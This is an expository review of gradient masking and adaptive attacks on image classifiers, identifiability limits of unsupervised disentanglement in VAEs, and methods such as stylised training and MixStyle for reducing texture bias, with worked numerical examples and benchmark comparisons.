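A defended network may have no useful gradients for an attacker to follow, so it can defeat gradient-based attacks without becoming any harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied this effect, called gradient masking.

For example, a classifier might compute a score s, answer "square" if s is positive, and report the probability of a square as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient of its loss on a square is proportional to 1 − p. At s = 2 this is about 0.12, which is large enough for an attack. Multiplying every score by ten raises this score to 20. Then 1 − p falls to about 0.000000002, and ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, so the one-step attack leaves the image unchanged. But multiplying by ten doesn't change any score's sign, so the new classifier gives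 the same answer as the old one on every image. Any perturbation that fools one fools the other, and an attacker can find it by attacking the original.

Some defences mask gradients by design, because they add randomness or include an operation with no usable derivative. The classifier with two codes has no such component once the decoders are gone, so any masking would have to be an accident of training. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, and the published results allow a check on four of them:

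| Warning sign | Result for the two-code network |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | No. On FaceScrub at 0.05, the iterative attack succeeded 60.7% of the time and the one-step attack 38.9%. |
| Attacks without access to the gradients beat those with it | Possibly. On MNIST, local search reached 57.8% and the one-step attack at most 38.5%. |
| Very large perturbations don't reach 100% success | Yes, for the one-step attack. It reached 38.5% at size 0.5, where flat grey would give about 90%. |
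| Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss | Duan and colleagues report no such search. |
| A larger size limit doesn't increase success | No. One-step success on MNIST rose from 8.8% at 0.1 to 38.5% at 0.5. |

Neither of the two suspicious results is conclusive. Duan and colleagues give no size limit for the local search, so it may have won by making bigger changes. A single step of 0.5 can overshoot and fail even when the gradient is good. The evidence shows that the published success rates are too low, but not that the gradients are masked or that the method is useless. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that masking and real robustness may both be present when a network does well against white-box attacks and only fairly well against black-box ones. Both could be present here.

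Passing all five checks would not have ruled out obscured gradients either. Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had nonetheless commonly come to treat the list as a sufficient test. They were writing about defences that inject random noise into the network. Such defences often appear robust because they obscure gradients.

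A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on obscured gradients. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of the six randomly switches off units in the network, and its inventors had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% with perturbations of size 0.031. A network trained adversarially against a strong iterative attack kept 47% accuracy at the same size.

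### Later defences based on disentangling

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) is about variational autoencoders, which encode each image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. An attacker alters an image slightly so that its distribution matches that of a different image, and the decoder then reconstructs the different image. As a defence, Willetts and colleagues used a penalty that other researchers had introduced to encourage disentanglement. It penalises total correlation, a measure of how far the entries of the code are from being statistically independent. Willetts and colleagues also built the Seatbelt-VAE, a hierarchical version with several layers of codes.

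They trained classifiers on the codes and attacked the autoencoders. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 16% with a standard autoencoder, 26% with the penalty and 39% with the hierarchical version. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 15%, 46% and 57%. The defences reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images, which was already low, from 57% with the standard autoencoder to 48–49% with the other two.

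Willetts and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider clouds rather than to disentanglement. In their account, the penalty widens the clouds so that those from different images overlap. Nearby codes then have to represent similar images, which leaves an attacker fewer sudden jumps to exploit. They found no simple relation between robustness and a standard disentanglement score. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) likewise concludes that these penalties can help whether or not the code separates the factors. This fits the MNIST result from Duan and colleagues, where the need to redraw the image accounted for most of the gain at small and moderate sizes.

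Willetts and colleagues used more thorough attacks than two or three gradient steps. They ran an optimiser, tried three attack objectives, and adapted the attack to the hierarchical model by targeting all its layers at once. But in the classification tests, the attacks were designed to imitate the code of an image from another class. An attack aimed directly at making the classifier err might have done more damage.

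Other researchers use "disentangling" to mean separating features that an attacker can easily alter from features that resist attack. This split need not correspond to shape, colour or pose. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (2019) trains a set of variational autoencoders for each class, with one code for each kind of feature, and reports success in a white-box test. It offers no guarantee against new attacks, a reasonable caution given that the same researchers had just found errors in the published evaluation of another detector and bypassed it with an adaptive attack. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) makes a similar split without a decoder and reports a cleaner separation than earlier methods, but this does not show that the method withstands an adaptive attack.

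There is also newer evidence that attacks on autoencoders have been too weak. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, point out that some layers nearly flatten certain directions of their input and so pass almost no gradient back along them. An attack that relies on the gradient from the final output can then stall. Their attack instead maximises

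δ* · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁)

where δ* is the change in the output and each δₖ is the change after layer k. If the gradient of δ* fades on its way back, the gradients from the earlier layers still give the attack a direction. Across five autoencoders, the new attack was significantly more damaging than existing ones.

That attack targets reconstructions, so it doesn't directly overturn the classification results from Willetts and colleagues. It does make those results harder to trust, because an older attack may have failed due to a lost gradient. All the favourable results for these defences come from the researchers who proposed them. None comes from a strong adaptive attack by an independent group, so we don't know whether any of the defences would survive one.

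### Testing a defence in 2025 and 2026

The principles that Carlini and colleagues set out in 2019 still describe good practice. Under these principles, researchers state how large a change the attacker may make and assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random choices it makes each time it runs. They run iterative attacks to convergence from several random starting points, and add transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients. They increase the size limit until the attack always succeeds, and count an image as a failure if any attack fools the network. For image classifiers, a common starting point is AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack. A new defence also needs an adaptive attack designed for it, because a fixed set can miss its particular weaknesses. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, for instance,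 report both standard and adaptive attacks.

The classifier with two codes is unusually simple to test against attacks. It no longer has its decoders when it is attacked, so a standard iterative attack can run on it without modification. Running such an attack to convergence on the plain network, the version with reconstruction only and the version with the warp would show how much robustness remains and whether separating appearance from geometry contributes to it.

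## Learning factors without labels, and why data alone cannot fix them

The appearance and geometry models use a split that was chosen in advance and built into the network. A more ambitious approach is to give a network unlabelled images and a general preference for independent entries, and leave it to find the factors. Most work of this kind uses variational autoencoders. Whether it can succeed depends on the researcher's assumptions, because images alone don't determine which factors produced them.

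### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

For each entry j of the code, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The model draws the entry at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder redraws the image from the result. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image and z is the code. The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, to measure how far q(z|x), the distribution the encoder outputs, is from p(z), a fixed prior in which the entries of z are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A standard VAE has β = 1, and *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) proposed larger values. Neuroscientists later compared the entries of such codes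 with single face cells in monkeys.

For normal distributions, the penalty is a sum over the entries:

KL = Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. An entry with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2 incurs a penalty of ½(2.25 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22) ≈ 2.25, so a standard VAE gains from using it only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. With β = 4, the penalty rises to 9. Details that affect few pixels are no longer worth encoding, which is why higher β often makes reconstructions worse, as *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) notes.

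To see why the penalty also favours independence, average it over all the images. It then splits into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is the information the code carries about the image. TC(z) is the total correlation, which Willetts and colleagues penalised in their defence against attacks, and it is zero only if the entries are independent. The last term compares the overall distribution of each entry with the prior. A larger β puts more weight on all three, so it discourages the code from carrying information about the image as well as discouraging dependence between entries. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the effect as a limit on the code's capacity. It argues that a network with little capacity will use it for the factor that reduces the reconstruction error most, and that raising the limit gradually lets the network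 encode one factor at a time.

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put the extra weight on total correlation alone, to avoid discarding information. FactorVAE estimates total correlation by training a second network to tell real codes from shuffled ones, in which each entry comes from a different image. If the entries are independent, shuffling makes no difference and the second network does no better than chance. DIP-VAE penalises correlations between entries directly. Some later methods quantise the code, restricting its parts to a limited set of learned values.

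### Two ways to score a code

Researchers usually test these models on computer-rendered images, because the scores require the true value of every factor. One common score is the mutual information gap (MIG):

1. For each factor, measure how much information each entry of the code gives about it.
2. Subtract the second-highest amount from the highest.
3. Divide by the factor's entropy, which is the total amount there is to know about it, and average over the factors.

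In the earlier example of squares and circles in two colours, shape and colour each have an entropy of one bit. The separate code, (shape, colour), contains each factor's full bit in one entry and none of it in the other, so its MIG is 1. In the rotated code, (shape + colour, shape − colour), each entry contains half a bit about each factor, so the MIG is 0. The mixed code, (shape × colour, colour), scores 0.5, because its second entry gives the colour exactly but neither entry alone contains any information about shape. The MIG ranks the mixed code above the rotated one, even though a linear readout can recover shape from the rotated code but not from the mixed one.

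DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compute it as follows:

1. Train a set of decision trees to predict each factor from the code, and record how much each prediction relies on each entry. This gives a table of importances, with a row for each factor and a column for each entry.
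2. For disentanglement, convert each column into shares and subtract their entropy from 1. An entry that helps to predict only one factor gets 1, and an entry equally useful for all of them gets 0. Average over the entries, giving more weight to the more important ones.
3. For completeness, do the same along the rows. A factor gets 1 if its prediction relies on a single entry.
4. For informativeness, measure how accurately the trees predict the factors.

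The table gives the scores for four codes that all identify every image exactly. These scores hold if the trees rely equally on entries that are equally useful.

| Code | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (shape, colour) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (shape, shape, colour) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| (2 × shape + colour, constant) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (shape + colour, shape − colour) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

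The third code puts both factors into one entry, which takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3. It gets a perfect MIG because the MIG doesn't measure whether an entry also contains another factor. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the MIG measures completeness rather than disentanglement.

The scores also rank trained models differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models of Shapes3D that look about equally well separated when one entry is varied at a time. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94). In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a version of DIP-VAE had the highest DCI score on the same dataset, 0.867, while β-VAE had the highest MIG, 0.169. A VQ-VAE, which uses a quantised code, scored at most 0.42 on any of the five measures,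 so quantising alone does not guarantee separation.

The same comparison included dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position. β-VAE disentangled these factors best, but a standard VAE was almost as informative. β-VAE's heavier penalty seems mainly to have rearranged the information in the code, which matters if the later task uses a simple readout or only a few labels.

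### Two factors rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose a set of images varies in an object's horizontal position a and its hue h, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

p(a, h) = (1/2π) · exp(−(a² + h²)/2)

Now rotate the axes by 45°:

u = (a + h)/√2,  v = (a − h)/√2

Since u² + v² = a² + h², the density has the same form in the new variables, so u and v are also independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image with a = 1 and h = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. If the object moves to a = 0 and keeps its hue, u falls to 0.71 and v to −0.71. Changing one true factor therefore changes both u and v.

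If one program draws images from a and h, another can take u and v, rotate them back to a and h, and draw in the same way. Both programs produce the same images with the same frequencies. *σ-PCA* (2023) compares a normal distribution of this kind to a circle, which looks the same however one turns it. A learning algorithm that receives only the images can't determine which program made them. If its code matches a and h, it is entangled with respect to u and v, and vice versa. We prefer position and hue because of what we know about objects, and the distribution of the images contains no information about that preference. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem remains even with infinitely many images.

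*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version. For any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps f leave the distribution unchanged but make every output depend on every input (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). The theorem covers methods whose prior treats the entries as independent, including the VAEs above.

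Normal distributions are an especially difficult case. Other distributions are easier if the image is a linear mixture of the factors. For example, if two factors are uniformly distributed, their values fill a square, and rotating the square gives a diamond, so the correct axes are visible. Independent component analysis uses such departures from normality to recover the sources of a linear mixture.

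But rendering an image isn't linear, and a nonlinear generator can make the original factors impossible to identify from the data. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) gives a construction that stretches each factor until it is normally distributed, rotates the result, and undoes the stretching. For two factors uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.84) becomes (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). The new factors are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones.

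After a fixed rotation, position and hue still change the code along perpendicular lines, so the code could still be considered disentangled. However, the angle of rotation can also depend on the distance from the centre, and the distribution still stays the same. A change of hue then moves the code along a curve whose direction differs from place to place, so the code does not meet even the loosest definition of disentanglement.

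Restrictions on the decoder can rule out such cases. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) shows that, under assumptions including a piecewise linear true generator, a standard VAE can recover the factors up to a rotation or reflection. That would be enough for a linear readout, but not for a method that needs each factor in its own latent dimension.

### Why a β-VAE sometimes finds the right axes

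Under the theorem, learning factors without labels may still succeed in practice, but only with an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits the data.

The VAE has one such preference, because its encoder adds noise to each entry separately. Suppose that good reconstructions allow noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 in the position and 0.5 in the hue. If each entry has an overall standard deviation of 1, its average penalty is −ln σ, where σ is the standard deviation of its noise. With one entry for position and one for hue, the total is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 3.0. If the axes are rotated by 45°, noise in either entry affects the position, so both need a σ of 0.1. The total rises to about 4.6, because the hue is now encoded more precisely than good reconstructions require.

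The separate code has a lower penalty here, and a larger β increases the difference. But if position and hue required the same precision, both sets of axes would have the same penalty. So the preference depends on how strongly each factor affects the pixels, which may have nothing to do with what a person would call a factor.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the biases built into existing methods are enough to separate the factors without labels. They trained 12,600 models, covering six kinds of model (including β-VAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE), each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (starting points for training) on seven datasets. All the models used the same network design and codes of ten entries. The datasets were mostly renderings of simple shapes, cars and small scenes, along with the smallNORB photographs of toys.

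No method was consistently best at disentanglement. The type of model explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, on average. Type and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Good runs are hard to recognise without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between disentanglement scores and the quantities available during training, such as reconstruction error. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. On the metric used to choose them, these settings matched or beat random ones 59.3% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The figure rose to 80.7% when they kept the same dataset and changed only the seed, but choosing settings that way requires labels for that dataset.

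Heavier penalties made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, but most later tasks use the encoder's means instead, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. This can happen when the means of two entries vary together by amounts so small that the noise hides the correlation in the draws. DIP-VAE-I, the version that penalises correlations between the means, avoided the problem.

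To test whether disentanglement helps with later tasks, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each code, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. If disentanglement makes learning easier, a classifier trained on 100 examples should come closer to its accuracy with 10,000 when the code has a higher disentanglement score. They found no reliable relation between the two. Higher scores did go with higher accuracy on the dSprites variants and to some degree on Shapes3D, but hardly or not at all on other datasets such as Cars3D. Part of that relation may arise because some scores also reward codes that contain more information.

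The larger 2020 study, with more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, found the same overall pattern. One exception was Shapes3D, where decision trees learned more efficiently from codes with higher DCI or MIG scores.

These results count against the methods more than against disentanglement. Few of the models separated the factors well, so the experiment could not show much about the effects of a well-separated code. Predicting each factor is also an easy task that doesn't need much structure. Locatello and colleagues cite other work that found clear gains in learning abstract visual reasoning, where a network has to work out the rule behind a set of pictures. They tested all their own classifiers on images like the training images, so the experiment did not measure performance under distribution shift.

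### What extra information can settle

Factors are identifiable when the distribution of the data determines them, except for harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the entries. Extra information can make them identifiable by ruling out the rotated axes, even if it doesn't include the value of any factor.

Training on pairs of images that share a factor can rule out the rotated code by requiring an entry to stay the same across each pair. For example, two images might have the object in the same position, a = 1, but with hues h = 1 and h = −1. In terms of a and h, one entry stays the same. In the rotated code, the images are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so both entries change. The pairs need to cover enough factors, because if they only ever share position, training cannot use them to separate hue from lighting.

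In a video, a factor's current value usually predicts its next one. Suppose the correlation between successive frames is 0.9 for position and 0.1 for hue. Then the covariance between the current value of u and the previous value of v is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. The rotation can be detected because u and v look independent within a frame but are correlated across frames. If both factors had the same correlation over time, this covariance would be zero and wouldn't reveal the rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes later proofs that don't need the factors to differ in this way, provided the factors have enough dependence over time and are sufficiently far from normally distributed.

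Khemakhem and colleagues generalised the idea to any additional observed variable, such as a class label or the segment of a recording. The factors must be independent for each value of that variable, and their distributions must change with it. For example, if position has variance 4 and hue variance 1 in some segment, u and v have a covariance of 1.5 there, which rules them out as the factors. But the rotation goes undetected if the label only shifts the means of normally distributed factors. On synthetic data with known factors, a VAE that used the segment label closely approximated the true model, unlike one without it.

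**Interventions.** A robot that repaints an object without moving it produces much the same evidence as an image pair. The theory also covers interventions that change how often a factor takes each value, even when there are no matched before-and-after images. According to *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), proofs of this kind commonly assume that each intervention targets exactly one factor and removes its dependence on the others, and some require two sufficiently different interventions per factor. These conditions are realistic in a simulator but much less so for images collected from the internet.

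Training on several tasks can help separate factors if it favours readouts that use few entries of the code. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs shape and position to grasp objects, and position and colour to point at red ones. With one entry per factor, each task needs only two of the three entries, whereas with a rotated code each task generally needs all three. Without a preference for few entries, either code would fit the tasks equally well. The tasks must also differ in which factors they need, because factors that always appear together in them can still mix.

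### When the factors are correlated

So far, the true factors have been independent, and the right and wrong axes have fit the data equally well. In natural images, factors are often correlated. Träuble and colleagues showed in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) that the wrong axes can then fit the data better.

Suppose that larger objects tend to be redder, with a correlation of 0.8 between size and hue, and that size and hue each have variance 1. A code with one entry for size and one for hue inherits the correlation, so it can't match a prior with independent entries. For normal distributions, this mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 per image. Rotating the code by 45° gives two uncorrelated entries with variances 1.8 and 0.2, which match the prior exactly after rescaling. Training a VAE to maximise likelihood therefore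 encourages an entangled code, which mixes size and hue in each entry. Träuble and colleagues proved that, with correlated factors and an independent prior, no disentangled code can reach the best likelihood.

Correlated factors can still be separate, as the earlier example of mostly red squares showed. Suter and colleagues allow for this by letting factors share a common cause, such as a 3D printer that can make certain shapes only in certain colours, as long as the factors don't affect one another. When factors share a cause in this way, statistical independence is the wrong aim for training.

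Even with labels, the difficulty remains if training requires the parts of a code to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that if size and hue are correlated, the part of a code that encodes size can't be independent of the part that encodes hue. It proposes conditional independence instead. Among objects of the same size, for example, the part for size should carry no information about the part for hue. This requirement is compatible with the correlation in the data, and the resulting codes were more robust when the correlation changed.

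### Conditions from 2025 and 2026, and natural images

Recent theory relies less on assumptions about how often factor values occur. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines independence by how the factors act on the image, and proves that groups of factors are identifiable with minimal assumptions about their distribution, so correlated factors are less of an obstacle. The result also extends to generators that can't be inverted, where different factor values may give the same image.

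*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) combines two conditions. The first is that small changes in different factors must change the image, treated as a list of pixel values, in perpendicular directions. The second is that every combination of factor values must be possible, however rare. The paper's example is altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. The reason for the second condition is clearest when factors have limited ranges. The possible values of two such factors fill a square. Rotating the square produces a diamond, which violates the condition because an extreme value of one coordinate allows only one value of the other.

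The perpendicular condition is harder to accept for natural images. If a bright bar covers three and a half pixels, making it brighter changes all four pixels it touches, the last one half as much as the others, while making it longer changes only the last one. The angle between these two changes is about 74°. For a bar a hundred pixels longer, the angle is close to 90°, so higher resolution can reduce this problem. It doesn't help with a plain grey card, where a brighter lamp and a paler surface change every pixel in the same way.

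*Block Disentanglement in CRL* makes weaker assumptions about the strength, coverage and variety of the interventions, but guarantees only that blocks of factors separate from one another. This may be enough for robustness, since a classifier could ignore a whole block that describes the background without knowing what each entry represents.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes two properties that matter for large networks trained on photographs. Representations are statistically identifiable if separate training runs give the same code up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if the code matches the true factors. The paper also allows for approximate agreement, within a tolerance ε, which is more realistic for trained networks. It notes that networks trained in quite different ways seem to be converging on similar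 representations. But their codes could agree and still mix position with hue, especially if the transformation relating them is allowed to be a rotation.

Change over time is perhaps the condition in this section with the best support in natural data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* reports that the variances of components change noticeably over time in natural video, as the theory requires. The proofs also require those components to be independent within each segment, which is doubtful when objects cast shadows and hide one another. Checking whether a network has recovered the right factors is even harder, because ordinary photographs and videos aren't labeled with their true factors.

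## Training classifiers to rely less on texture and style

A classifier may not need to recover every factor behind a photograph and represent each one separately. If only texture and style change between training and test images, it may be enough to make the classifier rely less on them. Much of the work on this idea followed an experiment which suggested that networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape.

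### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another from a different category, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 everyday categories, and 48 photographs of textures. They kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly, so that later errors could not come from failing to recognize the original object or texture. They then used a style-transfer program to produce 1,280 cue-conflict images.

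Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Shape bias is the share of decisions that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people. For four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

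Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. A network that names the shape in 9 images out of 100, the texture in 1 and something else in the other 90 has a shape bias of 90%, although it rarely recognises either. Shape bias therefore measures a preference between two cues and is a poor guide to how well a network recognises shapes.

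### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training images rather than to the design of the networks. They tested a network that can only combine information within patches of 9 × 9 pixels. On ImageNet, its five best guesses included the right class for 70.0% of images, so local detail is nearly enough to solve the task. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. When trained and tested on these stylised images, the small-patch network reached only 10.0% by the same measure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

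The stylised training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also became more accurate on images with noise, changed contrast and most other distortions, though not blur. It came close to human accuracy without having trained on any of these distortions. Training on stylised and ordinary images together lowered the error score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed these gains to the shape bias, arguing that noise and bad weather easily disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

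One of their results fits this explanation less well. They also used the networks as a starting point for locating objects in photographs, a task where shape ought to help. The network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6, against 70.7 for the plain network and 74.0 for the one trained on both kinds of image. A strong shape bias was therefore not enough to improve the score. But the network trained only on stylised images was also worse at classifying ordinary photographs, which may have cancelled out a benefit.

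### Style as the mean and spread of a channel

The stylised training images came from a method that Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position. If the filter responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, the channel's mean reflects how much of that brushwork the image contains, and the positions of the high values show where it is. Huang and Belongie treat the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel as the style, and the spatial pattern as the content. To give image x the style of image y, they compute for every channel

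AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a channel of x has the values 1, 3, 1 and 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the same channel of y has mean 10 and standard deviation 4. Shifting and scaling x's values to match y's mean and standard deviation gives 6, 14, 6 and 14. The high values stay in the same places. A decoder then turns the altered channels back into an image.

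To check that these statistics carry style, Huang and Belongie trained style-transfer networks with and without a step that resets each image's means and standard deviations. The step sped up training even when all the images had the same contrast, but it helped much less when the images already had the same style.

However, the division between style and content is rough. A channel that responds to wheels has a higher mean for pictures of cars, so swapping that mean would remove information about the class.

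### Mixing styles inside the classifier

A classifier doesn't need finished stylised images. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, alter the statistics of its channels directly during training. They pair each image x with another image x̃ and mix their statistics:

- σ_mix = λ·σ(x) + (1 − λ)·σ(x̃)
- μ_mix = λ·μ(x) + (1 − λ)·μ(x̃)

They then replace σ(y) and μ(y) in the formula above with σ_mix and μ_mix, and the classifier still has to predict the class of x. The random weight λ is usually near 0 or 1, so one of the two styles tends to dominate. They turn the mixing off at test time.

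They tested the method on PACS, a benchmark with seven object classes in four styles. They trained each network on three styles and tested it on the fourth.

| Test style | Plain ResNet-18 | With MixStyle |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 77.0% | 84.1% |
| Cartoons | 75.9% | 78.8% |
| Photographs | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Sketches | 69.2% | 75.9% |
| Average | 79.5% | 83.7% |

These figures come from pairing images of different styles. Random pairs, which need no style labels, averaged 82.8%. Blending whole images pixel by pixel gave 78.5%, slightly worse than plain training.

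The gain depends on where the mixing happens. With random pairs, mixing after each of the first three of the network's four blocks of layers gave the 82.8% accuracy, but also mixing after the fourth cut it to 75.6%, evidently because the statistics at that depth carry information about the class. On another task, matching photographs of the same person across two datasets, mixing after the first two blocks worked better than mixing after the first three, so researchers have to find the boundary between style and content by trial for each task.

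Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, go further and replace the statistics with random numbers, which can produce styles that no training image has. On 400 cue-conflict images, this raised the number of decisions that follow shape from 63 to 86. Mixing the statistics of two training images raised the number to 82.

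*Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes Style-Agnostic Networks, or SagNets, which combine mixing with a penalty. During training, a second classifier receives each image's channel statistics imposed on the spatial pattern of a different image, and learns to predict the first image's class from style alone. The early layers are trained to make this classifier give every class the same probability, which pushes information about the class out of the statistics. The researchers discard the second classifier after training, so the finished network is no larger than a plain one.

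Increasing the weight of this penalty raised the shape bias and made it harder to tell from the network's code whether an image was an ordinary photograph or a cue-conflict image. Nam and colleagues take this as confirmation that shape-biased codes generalise better across styles. But the penalty changed both at once, so their correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. A network can also have similar codes for two sets of images without classifying both correctly.

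### Generated counterexamples and shared codes

In the example of squares and circles, a readout stopped using colour once it trained on images in which colour and shape were unrelated. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, generate such images instead of collecting them. One network draws a mask m in the shape of an object, another draws a texture f, and a third draws a background b. A fixed formula combines them at every pixel:

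image = m·f + (1 − m)·b

Choosing the class separately for each network might produce an image of a teapot with zebra stripes in the sea. Texture and background don't help a classifier that must name the teapot in thousands of such images.

The researcher must know in advance which factors to separate. Shape here means only the outline, so the mask leaves out contours inside it, such as the edge of a car door. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adds that the method can be computationally demanding and may not generalise, because each of the three networks is a large image generator.

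When the training images come from several known domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, another option is to learn a code that the domains share. Some methods train the encoder until a second network can no longer predict from the code which domain an image came from. Others split the classifier into domain-specific parts and a shared part, and rely on the shared part in a new domain. Nam and colleagues point out that this assumes the shared part will generalise, but it may not. For example, giraffes are yellowish in photographs, paintings and cartoons, so colour could remain in the shared code but be useless on pencil sketches.

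### Comparison with plain training

Most papers on these methods report gains over plain training, but they use different networks and choose settings in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on it, giving plain training and eight specialised methods the same networks and the same number of attempts to find good settings.

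When settings were chosen using held-out images from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. CORAL aligns the means and covariances of codes across domains. Two methods that train the encoder to hide which domain an image came from averaged 66.4% and 66.1%. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

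How researchers choose a method's settings can matter more than the method itself. On the coloured digits, a benchmark introduced alongside invariant risk minimisation, that method scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5% when the settings were chosen using labelled images from the test domain. When the settings were chosen using the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. The second comparison is the realistic one, because in practice nobody has labelled images from the test domain.

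The first release of DomainBed did not include MixStyle or SagNets, so it doesn't refute them, but it does show how much a stronger baseline matters. Plain training reached 85.7% on PACS, above the 83.7% that Zhou and colleagues reported for MixStyle, although with a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the network's size, careful tuning and strong augmentation. The augmentation included random colour changes and occasional conversion to grey, so their plain training already discouraged some reliance on appearance. However, *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and random seeds led to different settings from those behind the published results.

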